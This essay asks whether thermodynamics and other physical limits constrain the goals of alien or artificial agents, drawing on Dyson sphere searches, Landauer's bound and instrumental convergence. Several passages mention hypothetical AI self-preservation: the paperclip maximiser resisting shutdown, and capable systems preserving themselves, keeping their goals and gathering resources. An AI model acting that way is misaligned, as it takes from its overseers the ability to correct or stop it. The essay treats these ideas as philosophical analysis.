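# Whether physical laws limit how alien an agent's goals and behaviour can be

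## The argument from physical needs and the terms it uses

According to the argument from physical needs, no intelligent being could be entirely strange to humans. Anything that thinks and acts must obey thermodynamics and the conservation laws, wherever it came from. It must therefore use energy, matter, space and time, and defenders of the argument conclude that it must have needs humans can understand. Versions of the argument appear in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in philosophy and in forecasts about artificial intelligence. Critics reply that a mind could obey every physical law and still want things, or act for reasons, that no human could grasp. Both sides are discussing agents, which are physical systems that sense their surroundings and select actions that serve goals.

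### An unknown agent at a star

Suppose astronomers find a star that gives off too little visible light and too much infrared, and they rule out dust, background galaxies and every other natural cause. Some agent has surrounded the star with collectors to draw power from its light. Astronomers call such a structure a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1960 that they look for the heat it would give off. What can we infer about what this agent wants?

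The case is imaginary, and nobody has yet found a real one. Project Hephaistos, a search through about 5 million nearby stars, picked out ten red dwarfs with unexplained infrared light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues then observed two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope (*Project Hephaistos – IV*, 2026) and found a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, close enough for an older telescope to blur the two together. Background galaxies are now the leading explanation for all ten, according to *Project Hephaistos – III* (2026).

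Had one of the ten been genuine, some inferences would have come easily. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, starts from the premise that life and technology, almost by definition, exploit differences in free energy, which is energy that can still do work. A structure that does not go on storing energy must give out as much as it takes in. Wright's budget for it comes to

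$$L = \dot{E}_{\text{out}} + \dot{W}$$

where *L* is the power of the starlight coming in, *Ė*<sub>out</sub> is the power that leaves as waste heat, and *Ẇ* is the power that leaves as work. The last term is zero unless the structure sends out something like a radio beacon. A habitat full of gardens and a computer of the same size would therefore have the same budget, since in both cases everything arrives as starlight and departs as heat. We would learn how much power the agent uses and very little about what for. Zackrisson and his co-authors mention vessels, supercomputers, habitats and messages to other stars as possible uses. Wright adds that the thing might not even be a project: collectors could accumulate around a star as a species spread, much as a growing forest closes its canopy without anyone having planned one.

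In a 1966 passage that Wright quotes, Dyson wrote, "I do not need to discuss questions of motivation". His reason was that one technological society in a million might feel driven to do almost anything physically possible. Wright takes the same approach, and finds that the gross properties of a Dyson sphere vary by only a factor of a few, whatever its owners do with the energy. Astronomers can therefore search for Dyson spheres without guessing at the owners' motives, but the heat they detect would reveal little about those motives.

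### The five steps

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Every agent is a physical system.
2. A system that goes on sensing, computing and acting uses free energy, matter, space and time.
3. So every agent has needs.
4. Agents act to meet their needs.
5. Humans can understand action of that kind.

Step 1 is true by the definition of "agent" given above, which excludes ghosts and gods. Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information*, a manuscript on how extraterrestrial civilisations would behave, also excludes them by considering only physical beings within our own spacetime. Step 2 is a matter of physics. There is even a minimum amount of heat, the Landauer bound, that a system must release when it erases one bit of information. An agent cannot escape these physical requirements by becoming very efficient. *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019) gives the example of computers,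 which now use several orders of magnitude less energy per calculation than those of the 1960s. Their total energy consumption has nevertheless grown by several orders of magnitude, and all of that energy ends up as heat.

Step 3 moves from what an agent "uses" to what it "needs". The first is a physical term, but the second is at least partly not. A physical requirement is something without which a system stops working, whether or not the system pursues it. A need, in the sense used in the argument, is a physical requirement that the agent's own behaviour is organised to meet. In *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature*, Vidal and Kadian (2026) explore the speculative idea that certain double stars, in which a dense star pulls matter off its companion, are living things that feed on stars. Part of their case is the large flow of energy per kilogram in these systems, but they acknowledge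 that non-living things can have a large flow too. A burning candle runs at about 100 watts per kilogram, against about 2 for a human body. The candle requires wax but does nothing to get it. They also consider Old Faithful, the geyser in Yellowstone, where underground heat, steam pressure and the weight of the water column form a feedback loop that keeps the eruptions regular, but nobody thinks the geyser is looking after itself. Vidal and Kadian conclude that a high flow of energy is necessary for life but not sufficient, and that one must also find signs of control over the flow. We therefore assumed a good deal when we called the thing in the dimmed star example an agent, and no measurement of its power would have justified the word.

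If "need" has the strict sense just given, an agent with a need already behaves so as to meet it, so step 4 adds almost nothing and the argument depends on step 3. If "need" instead covers whatever a system requires, step 3 follows directly from step 2, but the definition no longer settles whether agents act to meet their needs. On either reading, the argument has to include a claim about behaviour, which thermodynamics does not supply.

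We call behaviour explicable if a human could state and follow the reasons for it, given enough evidence and time. If all five steps are true, they support the weak conclusion that some of every agent's behaviour is explicable. That may be very little of its behaviour. We might understand why the agent at the star repairs its collectors, but nothing else it ever does.

The strong conclusion is that no agent's goals can be wholly alien. If keeping the power on counts as a goal, this follows easily for every agent that has it, because that agent shares at least one goal with us. But people who wonder what an alien wants are hardly asking about that. They want to know what it keeps the power on for, and the five steps do not show that this must be anything like our own goals. Writers who want to go further usually appeal to something besides thermodynamics. Marvin Minsky, in *Communication with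 Alien Intelligence*, argued that shared limits of space, time and materials would lead aliens to think in ways like ours, and Sky at Night Magazine's *Why extra-terrestrial life might not seem so 'alien' after all* appeals to laws of biology.

### Means and ends

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that the agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses the standard example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It pursues steel, electricity and its own survival only as instrumental goals, because without them there would be fewer paperclips.

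Lane builds his whole account on this distinction. He writes that we can know nothing about a civilisation's ultimate goals, but we can infer that it will try to preserve itself and amass resources, since almost any ultimate goal would give it reason to. He therefore keeps the weak conclusion but, where knowledge of final goals is concerned, gives up the strong one.

Ted Sanders states the physical argument plainly, but without the distinction, in a recent Effective Altruism Forum post, *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, which is good at one task; AGI is the general kind). He took the text, lightly edited, from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a contest entry that puts at 0.4 per cent the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Sanders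 argues that an AI must obey the conservation of energy, however intelligent it becomes. To affect the world, it will need an energy industry, with equipment to extract energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon. The Carnot limit will cap the share of heat that its engines can turn into work at 1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub>, where the two temperatures are those between which an engine runs. It will have to move energy from where it collects it to where it uses it, probably through branching networks like our grids and pipelines. Sanders suspects that whatever it builds will be something humans had at least considered, and he adds evidence from chess programs.

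The argument from physical needs concerns the means an agent uses, not its goals. A system that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to cover a continent with paperclips would both need generators, and nobody could tell from the generators which system had built them. The post opens with a doubt about whether humans could comprehend the "motivations and powers" of a superintelligence, but its answer addresses only the powers.

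The argument may claim too much even about an agent's powers. One commenter on the post pointed out that life itself runs on nanotechnology, and asked why a paperclip maximiser would forgo such methods and use only ordinary factories. Cells obeyed the conservation of energy for billions of years before anyone knew how they worked. The conservation law implies that a superintelligence must get its energy from somewhere, but the claim that its equipment would look familiar is a further guess, perhaps a reasonable one, about how much of the space of possible machines human engineers have already explored.

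### What "alien" can mean

People who call a mind alien may mean that it has final goals no human has, that it does things no human would predict, or that it acts for reasons no human could follow. These meanings are easy to confuse, but a mind can be alien in one sense and not in another.

The paperclip maximiser has an alien final goal, since no human values paperclips above everything else for their own sake. But its reasoning is easy to follow. It resists being switched off because it cannot make paperclips while it is off. One could even predict its behaviour in broad outline.

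Programs that play the board game go have surprised people with their moves, though their goal, winning, is an ordinary human one. Another commenter on Sanders's post notes that the best programs open with moves that human players in 2015 thought were bad, such as an early invasion of the corner. People have since studied these moves and now play them too, so people can come to understand an action that none of them predicted.

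There is no agreed real example of a reason that no human could follow, so this one is invented. Suppose the agent at the star has shut its collectors for an hour every ninth day for a thousand years, and astronomers can predict the next shutdown to the minute. Suppose also that its final goal is to understand mathematics, which some humans share. The goal is familiar and the action is predictable, but the reason for the shutdowns depends on a consideration that no human mind could take in, however long the agent spent explaining it. A mind whose reasons were all like this would be opaque, meaning that no human could follow them, whatever the evidence and time. Such a case may not be possible, even though it can be described, because perhaps any reason can be broken into pieces small enough for a patient human to follow.

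### Predicting moves and predicting results

One can often predict the result of an agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves, so unpredictable action should worry people less than it does. Some critics have objected that superintelligent systems would be inherently unpredictable, so nothing useful can be said about them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer with the example of a chess game against a program that has enormous computing power. You cannot predict its next move, because you would have to play as well as it does, but you can predict with great confidence that it will win. A win becomes easier to predict as the program gets stronger, even though its moves become harder to guess.

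Eliezer Yudkowsky raises the same puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence*. He cannot predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, or those of a lesser grandmaster. If he had to guess, he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player must therefore be about who will win rather than which moves each will make.

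This reasoning is harder to apply to the star, because in chess the rules define winning, so we know what the program is trying to do. Without that knowledge we couldn't predict the outcome, since an equally skilful program that was trying to lose as elegantly as possible would end up in a different position. We have no rulebook for an unknown agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply, in effect, that certain results serve so many goals that we can predict them anyway. A capable system with a fixed goal will probably preserve itself, keep its goal and gather resources. These outcomes are all instrumental, and each is a broad class, like "some position in which the program has won".

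They are also broad enough to allow disagreement about what astronomers would observe. Lane accepts that any advanced civilisation would aim to preserve itself and gather resources, but he sees no reason for it to want ever more energy, because better technology would reduce what it needs. He thinks it would want information from other stars, so on his account the star might never have dimmed.

### Which step the opponents reject

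Opponents of the argument hold that a mind could meet every physical need and still be incomprehensible to humans. It would gather power, shed heat and repair its energy collectors, all of which humans would fully understand. But the rest of its behaviour might serve a goal that meant nothing to them, or have no reason they could recognise. On this view, physical laws determine what resources a mind needs in order to act, but not what goals it pursues.

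Hardly anyone who takes this view disputes steps 1 and 2. Sanders says only that a superintelligence would very likely not overturn the known laws of physics, so an opponent could appeal to new physics, but the usual objections are to later steps. People who think some agents are more like the candle than we suppose reject step 3. A machine that its owners power and repair has many physical requirements, but its own behaviour need not be organised around any of them. The same people would accept step 3 and reject step 4 if "need" is used in the looser sense. They could also cite an agent that will reach its final goal within the hour and does nothing to secure its power for tomorrow.

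Stephen Wolfram's view casts doubt on the same two steps. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he argues that swirling patterns on some planet could be computationally as sophisticated as anything on Earth, and that we should then count them as intelligence, though of an alien kind. If he is right, it is not obvious that every intelligence has needs or acts to meet them. A defender can answer that a swirl selects no actions and so is not an agent. This answer preserves the two steps but limits them to things that select actions.

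People usually object to step 5 by pointing to animals. Sanders mentions the dog and the chimpanzee, which have little hope of comprehending human motives. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by Conitzer, compares the gap between us and a superintelligent system to the gap between ants and humans, and argues that it would be difficult even to instruct such a system sensibly. The comparison with animals probably does not refute step 5 as it stands, because step 5 is only about action that meets needs. A dog understands fairly well that its owner eats, even though it cannot make sense of its owner's tax return. The example of the dog may therefore count more against the strong conclusion than against any of the steps.

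One can also accept all five steps and reject the strong conclusion. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He also argues there that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue similar intermediate ones. Someone who accepts both claims can agree with Sanders about the power stations and still think they could serve almost any final goal.

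## What physics demands of anything that computes and acts

Step 2 of the argument is that any system that keeps sensing, computing and acting uses free energy, matter, space and time. People rarely dispute this, but they often give the wrong reason for it. Sanders, for instance, relies on the conservation of energy, but conservation alone would allow an agent to run without using up free energy.

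### Why conservation of energy is not enough

According to the first law of thermodynamics, energy changes form but never appears or disappears, so nobody uses it up. The Earth, for example, sends almost exactly as much energy back into space as it receives from the Sun. If the first law were the only constraint, an agent could reuse the same joule for ever.

The second law prevents this. Rothstein's *Generalized Life*, a 1979 article for the magazine *Cosmic Search*, gives the example of a spinning wheel that slows down through friction and leaves its bearing hot. All the energy is still there, but heating the bearing will not set the wheel spinning again. Physicists measure this one-way change by entropy, which is proportional to the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements a thing could have while looking the same from outside. Total entropy never falls, and in real processes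 it rises. The energy of the wheel's motion can do work, but not once it has spread among the atoms of the bearing and the air of the room. An agent therefore uses up free energy and has to get rid of entropy as it goes.

Consider an engine that takes in heat *Q*<sub>hot</sub> from a source at temperature *T*<sub>hot</sub>, does work *W*, passes heat *Q*<sub>cold</sub> to its surroundings at *T*<sub>cold</sub>, and returns to its original state. By the first law, *Q*<sub>hot</sub> = *W* + *Q*<sub>cold</sub>. Heat carries an entropy equal to its amount divided by its temperature, so by the second law

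$$\frac{Q_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{cold}}} \ge \frac{Q_{\text{hot}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad W \le Q_{\text{hot}}\left(1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}\right).$$

This is the Carnot limit that Sanders also cites. If the two temperatures are equal, the engine can do no work. An agent inside a furnace at a perfectly uniform temperature could use none of the enormous amount of energy around it, because it needs both a heat source and somewhere colder to dump heat.

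### The price of erasing a bit

The second law also applies to thinking. Take a memory that holds one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and reset it to 0. Before the reset it could have been in either of two states, which is an entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy is zero. The total cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. They gain entropy *Q*/*T* when they receive heat *Q* at temperature *T*. Therefore

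$$Q \ge kT \ln 2.$$

That is the Landauer bound, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. It is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit at 300 K, about room temperature, and 2.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per bit at 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation that fills space.

Physicists reached this result partly through a thought experiment about a very small agent. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that watches the molecules in a divided box and opens a door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. One side grows hot and the other cold, apparently without any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The demon senses its surroundings and selects actions that serve a goal, so it is about the simplest agent anyone has described. *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017) recounts how physicists resolved the puzzle. Leo Szilard thought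 that measuring the molecules must create entropy. Landauer realised that some measurements need not, and Charles Bennett pointed out that the demon has to remember what it has seen. Eventually it must clear its memory, which creates more entropy than the sorting removed. Experiments have since confirmed the predictions of Landauer's principle.

Some critics call Landauer's principle false or trivial. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, answers both objections, though he grants that the principle is in a sense only a restatement of the second law. This helps the argument from physical needs, since anyone who accepts the second law has already accepted that erasing information dissipates heat.

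The minimum energy that the Landauer bound sets for erasing a bit is tiny, however. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at 300 K would be enough for at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second, and real brains come nowhere near that number. In an interview by Frankel (2022), in *The Thermodynamic Limits of Intelligence*, the physicist David Wolpert calls the theoretical minimum insignificant even when scaled up to a whole brain. Yet the brain uses a fifth of our calories, despite strong evolutionary pressure to use less. Wolpert concludes that other constraints must be responsible. Evolution had to build brains out of noisy neurons, and engineers have to build phones out of one particular kind of transistor. How much power an agent needs depends mostly on what it is made of, which the Landauer bound does not determine.

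In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, Li (2026) tries to draw a much stronger conclusion from the bound. He caps the rate at which an agent can update its picture of the world at its power divided by *kT* ln 2, and argues that any agent under such a cap must represent the world in discrete symbols that combine with one another. If so, language and logic would be physical necessities, which would strongly support step 5, the claim that humans can understand what agents do to meet their needs. I doubt that the derivation works. Li limits the length of the shortest program for an agent's update rule, but Landauer's principle concerns the number of bits the agent erases when it applies the rule. The length doesn't determine the number of bits erased, because a very short rule can erase an entire memory and a very long one may erase nothing. The cap is also so high that it is hard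 to see how it could force agents to think in a particular way.

### Computing without erasing

An agent might avoid Landauer's bound by never erasing anything, because the bound applies only to steps that lose information. A machine that adds two numbers and keeps only the total has lost information, but if it also keeps one of the numbers, it can recover the other and run the step backwards. Bennett holds that a suitable mechanism could in principle carry out any logically reversible step like this without a net increase in entropy.

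He also found a way to make whole computations reversible, which *Entropy Generation by a Maxwell Demon* describes. The machine keeps a full record as it computes, copies the answer onto a blank tape, and then runs the computation in reverse, which clears the record without erasing it. Only the copy of the answer remains, and no energy has to be dissipated until someone erases it. According to Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, if the ordinary computation takes time *t* and memory *m*, the reversible one takes time proportional to *t* and memory of order *m* *t*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *a* can be as small as one likes.

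Some energy losses remain even so. One comes from error correction, which erases information by taking several wrong states to a single right one. An engineer can make errors rare by storing each bit behind a high energy barrier *E*, because the chance that thermal noise will knock the bit over the barrier is proportional to *e*<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>. For a barrier of 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, that factor is roughly 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> at room temperature. Error correction then loses a very small but nonzero amount of energy.

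New observations are harder to deal with. An agent usually cannot undo the recording of an observation by running backwards, because the world has since changed. It must either keep the observation forever or spend energy erasing it, and a finite memory eventually fills up. Sandberg notes that a planet-sized computing system might ignore the outside world altogether, but a system that senses nothing is no longer an agent by our definition.

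A machine that has to finish in a finite time will lose some energy to friction or electrical resistance, because a process is perfectly reversible only in the limit where it runs infinitely slowly. An agent that acts also needs energy to move matter and repair damage. Sandberg concludes that large computing systems will have to use energy on errors, contact with the environment and physical work, but that the amounts are "relatively modest".

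So step 2 is true, but it sets no minimum power. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, but no law fixes how many bits an agent must erase per second. One watt, spent just above 2.7 K, is enough for nearly 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> erasures a second, more than five times the maximum for the 20-watt brain. An agent in a cold place could run on far less than a watt if it thought slowly and seldom observed its surroundings. Defenders of the argument can say that every agent uses free energy, but not that every agent uses much of it or will ever run short of it.

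### Memory that predicts nothing

An agent also pays for remembering the wrong things. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider a system that responds to a changing signal, as a molecule in a cell responds to its chemical surroundings. Each time the signal changes it does work on the system, and the system then relaxes into a new state while in contact with a heat bath at temperature *T*. The system's state at any moment carries some information about the signal's present value, *I*<sub>mem</sub>. It also carries some information about the signal's next value, *I*<sub>pred</sub>. Still and her co-authors call the difference between them "nostalgia". Added up over the whole run, it sets a minimum for the average work that the system wastes:

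$$kT\,(I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}) \le \langle W_{\text{diss}} \rangle.$$

The formula measures information in nats, and one bit equals ln 2 nats. The two sides are exactly equal if we consider only the moments when the signal changes. The relaxation between those moments can only add to the waste.

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin at every step and a sensor records which face is up. The sensor stores one bit that doesn't help predict the next toss, so it wastes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy per step. If the coin instead has a 90% chance of keeping the same face at each step, the stored bit gives about 0.53 bits of information about the next face, and the minimum waste falls to 0.47 *kT* ln 2. If the coin never turns over, the minimum is zero.

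Quenneville and Sivak (2018) tested the inequality on simple models in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*. Nostalgia accounts for all of the dissipation when the signal changes very slowly, but only part of it when the signal changes faster. The proof of the inequality assumes that the system does not affect the signal. Agents do affect their surroundings, so the proof covers their sensing better than their acting.

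A system with a memory has to be predictive only if it is to run at the greatest possible efficiency. An agent with power to spare can also store information about the past that doesn't help it predict anything. For example, an agent whose final goal was to preserve a perfect record of past coin tosses would use the extra energy needed to keep it. The predictions also concern whatever signal drives the system, which for a creature somewhere else may be something we have never measured. It therefore doesn't follow that every mind must model the world, or that all minds are alike in this respect.

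### Limits on size and speed

Space and time, which step 2 mentions alongside energy, matter because no signal travels faster than light. Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time the system takes for one basic operation. In a human brain the two are about equal, since signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second across 0.1 metres and a neuron's cycle lasts about a millisecond. A mind like ours that ran at the same speed but signalled with light could be about 30,000 kilometres across before delays slowed it down. If it ran a million times faster, it would have to fit into 30 metres. Light takes more than a quarter of an hour to cross the Earth's orbit, so a mind spread around a star can't be both quick and closely unified. Its parts might still be quick. Sandberg points out that local systems do most of the fast work in our own brains, though we tend to credit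 the slower conscious mind.

Energy limits speed in another way. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest level can pass through at most 2*E*/*h* fully distinguishable states a second, where *h* is Planck's constant. (The limit is 4*E*/*h* for a system that only flips between two states.) One joule therefore allows about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> changes of state a second. This bound rules out infinitely fast thought. It does not add to the agent's fuel consumption, because the agent must have the energy but need not turn it into heat.

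The Bekenstein bound does something similar for memory. A region of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

$$I \le \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits, where *c* is the speed of light and *ħ* is *h*/2π. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of ten centimetres this is about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. Nobody knows how to build anything close to it. Sandberg gives a lower figure of about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits for a litre of light with the energy of one kilogram. No finite agent can remember everything, but these bounds leave room for minds vastly larger than ours.

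Heat becomes a limit much sooner. Sandberg considers a molecular computer with 10<sup>12</sup> bits in each cubic centimetre, each switching 10<sup>15</sup> times a second. Even at the Landauer bound, it would give off 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise. Larger objects are harder to cool because volume grows faster than surface area. By his formula, a solid ball that produces one watt per cubic metre reaches 600 K when its radius is about 22 kilometres. Human tissue produces around 2,000 watts per cubic metre, so a solid ball of it would reach that temperature at a radius of 11 metres. A very large mind must therefore be slow, energy-efficient, or spread out with plenty of radiators.

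### Rothstein's heat engines

Rothstein set out to show that the second law of thermodynamics not only sets limits but also favours the appearance of life and intelligence, in almost any material. He starts with a system between a hot source and a cold sink, like the Earth between the Sun and space. At first the system is disorganised. It gives out as much heat as it takes in and does no work, so it produces entropy as fast as the two temperatures allow. Rothstein then appeals to a theorem that a system under steady conditions settles into the state that produces entropy most slowly. An engine that does useful work or stores energy produces entropy more slowly than a system that just lets heat through, so he argues that the disorganised system will tend to become an engine.

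Not every lump of matter can do this, and a metal bar can be warmed and cooled for years without changing much. Rothstein gives a tub of ice, water and salt as a more promising example. Salt dissolves in the water but not in the ice, so freezing and melting act as a switch that turns dissolving off and on. Over many cycles the salt can gather in one part of the tub, and the difference in concentration stores energy, as it does in nerves and electric eels. The tub also has a memory, because its present state is a record of its past. With enough switches and enough memory, one can build a computer. Rothstein calls the products of this process "well-informed heat engines".

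That recipe does not require carbon. In the interior of a neutron star, nuclei with thousands of particles might take the place of large molecules, in a sea of neutrons instead of water. Very cold places might have patterns of tiny magnets, which ordinary warmth would scramble. He also considers vortices in superfluids, clouds of thin plasma, and even assemblies of galaxies. Sandberg, who looked at neutron stars as possible computers, was more doubtful. He thought that their superfluid bulk would store information poorly, and that nobody yet knew whether denser forms of matter could hold stable structures.

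A more serious difficulty is the theorem. It holds close to equilibrium, where each flow is proportional to the forces that drive it. Suppose there are two forces. We hold *X*<sub>1</sub>, say a temperature difference, fixed from outside, and leave *X*<sub>2</sub>, say a difference in concentration, free to adjust. The rate of entropy production is then

$$\sigma = L_{11}X_1^2 + 2L_{12}X_1X_2 + L_{22}X_2^2.$$

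Entropy production is lowest when *L*<sub>12</sub>*X*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>22</sub>*X*<sub>2</sub> = 0. The left-hand side is the flow of matter, so the minimum occurs exactly when that flow has stopped and the system is steady. The proof requires that the coefficients *L* are constant and that each force has the same effect on the other's flow. Lars Onsager showed in 1931 that these effects are equal for systems near equilibrium. With large forces the coefficients change and the proof fails.

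As Wolpert says in his interview with Frankel, living systems are all far from equilibrium, and equilibrium arguably means death. The tendency can also reverse, which is a bigger problem for Rothstein. When a shallow pan of oil is heated from below, with its top and bottom held at fixed temperatures, heat seeps upwards through the still oil if the temperature difference is small. If the difference is larger, the oil forms rolling cells, which carry heat faster and so produce entropy faster than still oil would. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) describes a more recent proposal that also points away from Rothstein's. Under this proposal, among equally accessible outcomes with similar energies, matter is more likely to end up in those whose history dissipated work more reliably.

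Rothstein saw part of the problem and replied that the theorem need be only a very rough approximation, since any engine with an efficiency above zero would do. This reply requires the theorem to be roughly right far from equilibrium, but in the pan of oil it has the wrong sign. The argument still supports the more modest claim that the second law permits memory and engines in many kinds of matter, provided something else gets them started. That is enough for step 2, which is about what agents use once they exist.

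His article also raises a problem for reaching step 5 by this route. He expected that in many cases we could not communicate with these beings, and that neither side might ever recognise a message from the other. The inhabitants of a neutron star might sense only currents of nuclear particles, and no signal from us could reach them. At best we might notice a small irregularity in the star's pulses and explain it some other way. If we made contact with a cold magnetic creature, we would probably kill it. We also could not talk to a being whose attention took ten million years to get, or to one that lived for less than a nanosecond.

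We would lack the evidence and time to understand beings like this, though they could be understood in principle. He even assumes that we would share a concern for survival with them, because he defines intelligence as the ability to play "survival games", in which a system gathers information and computes a response that saves it from destruction. By that definition every intelligent being tries to survive, including, as he admits with some discomfort, a virus that mutates to attack a new variety of wheat. But the concern for survival comes from his definition, not from the second law.

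### Looking for the heat

If an agent uses a large part of a star's output, the second law has a consequence that astronomers can check. The agent could avoid shedding heat only by storing the energy or beaming it away, and Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, explains why neither can absorb a star's whole output for long. Chemical storage holds about one electronvolt per atom. At that rate a store with the mass of the Earth would be full in less than a day. Almost everything must come out as heat, and its temperature is easy to work out. A shell of radius *r* that radiates outwards and gives off the star's whole luminosity *L* settles at

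$$T = \left(\frac{L}{4\pi\sigma r^2}\right)^{1/4},$$

where *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. For the Sun and a shell at the Earth's distance this gives 394 K, and the shell shines most brightly at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. A small ball at the same distance that radiated in all directions would be cooler, at 278 K.

Dyson's 1960 paper described a shell, but according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), he soon told his critics that he meant a swarm of separate collectors, since a solid sphere would be unstable. Either structure would give off much the same heat. Later searches for this heat have relied heavily on WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths up to 22 micrometres.

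The Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies (G-HAT) survey looked for galaxies full of collectors. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith and his colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies that appear as more than points in WISE images. They modelled each as an ordinary galaxy plus waste heat equal to some fraction of its starlight, and found none in which the fraction was above 85 per cent. The limit is loose because dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared, so a galaxy forming many stars can look much like one full of collectors.

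Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in the fifth paper of the same series, separated the two better. They took 129 nearby galaxies with measurements in 24 bands, from the ultraviolet to the infrared, and fitted stars, dust, active black holes and Dyson spheres together. The fit requires the starlight that collectors absorb to equal the heat they give off. To check the method, they added artificial swarms to the data in 1,419 test cases, and could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight in quiet galaxies. None of the 129 galaxies needed a Dyson sphere to explain its measurements. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight.

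*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers far more galaxies, about 20,000, and sets limits of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent of the starlight. Curtis and colleagues object that these limits are based on the middle of the sample and do not measure any individual galaxy. The survey also excluded every galaxy whose infrared colours resembled those of a starburst or an active black hole, so it might have excluded galaxies with the waste heat it was meant to detect.

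Project Hephaistos, which searched about 5 million stars and found ten unusual red dwarfs, looked closer to Earth, within about 1,000 light years. According to *Project Hephaistos – III*, the best fits to the ten were partial Dyson spheres at roughly 100 to 275 K that blocked between 6 and 17 per cent of the starlight. The stars looked like normal red dwarfs, and those with spectra showed no sign of being young, as stars with so much dust usually would be.

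Follow-up studies then cast doubt on most of the candidates. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) traced the radio emission near candidate G to an active black hole in a background galaxy, more than five arcseconds from the star. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked the other nine against older images and found clear contamination in two, suggestive evidence in a third and marginal evidence in four. Only candidates D and I showed no obvious sign of it. But D was one of the two stars that the James Webb telescope observed, and it too turned out to have a galaxy beside it, so a check of archival images can evidently miss a contaminant.

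Zackrisson and colleagues also showed why the original search had underestimated the risk of false alarms from background galaxies. The chance that a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star is about 1.2 in 100,000. The search team applied this chance only to the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three false alarms. But a star may be in that group only because a bright galaxy lies behind it. Applying the chance to all 5 million stars gives about 60 false alarms. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, since other tests would rule out many of those galaxies, but ten false alarms were clearly possible.

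At least one new case is open. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) reports an excess that appears in every available exposure and is centred near the star. Warm dust could explain it, and WISE data cannot show whether the heat comes from the star's surroundings or from a hidden source almost directly behind it.

### What a null result rules out

Curtis and colleagues found nothing, which is evidence that civilisations don't commonly capture a quarter of their galaxy's light and give it off at a few hundred kelvin. But their search would have missed a much larger range of agents. In a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, a civilisation could use a tenth of a per cent of the light, the output of a hundred million average stars, and go unnoticed in nearly all these surveys.

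Some schemes would be too faint to detect. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) describes a way of drawing energy from a star's rotation that would supply about 10<sup>18</sup> watts, some 50,000 times what humanity uses now, but give off only a hundred-millionth of the heat of a full Dyson sphere. WISE could not detect it at the distances of the stars in that study.

Other structures would be too cold for most searches, which can detect only those at about 100 to 600 K. Garrett argues that a civilisation that mainly computes would prefer the outskirts of its planetary system, because each erasure takes thirty times less energy at 10 K than at 300 K. It would need enormous radiators, about 425 square metres per watt at 12 K, and would glow at wavelengths that WISE did not cover. Wright expects the opposite because material is hard to obtain. He calculates that a complete shell needs sixteen times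 the mass to double its computing rate, so a small, hot structure may be best. Garrett replies that nobody can say in advance whether a civilisation would run short of mass or of energy. Both accept the same thermodynamics, but the temperatures they would search for differ by hundreds of degrees because they disagree about what the builders would want to economise on. A further proposal, the aestivation hypothesis, is that a civilisation might sleep until the universe is colder.

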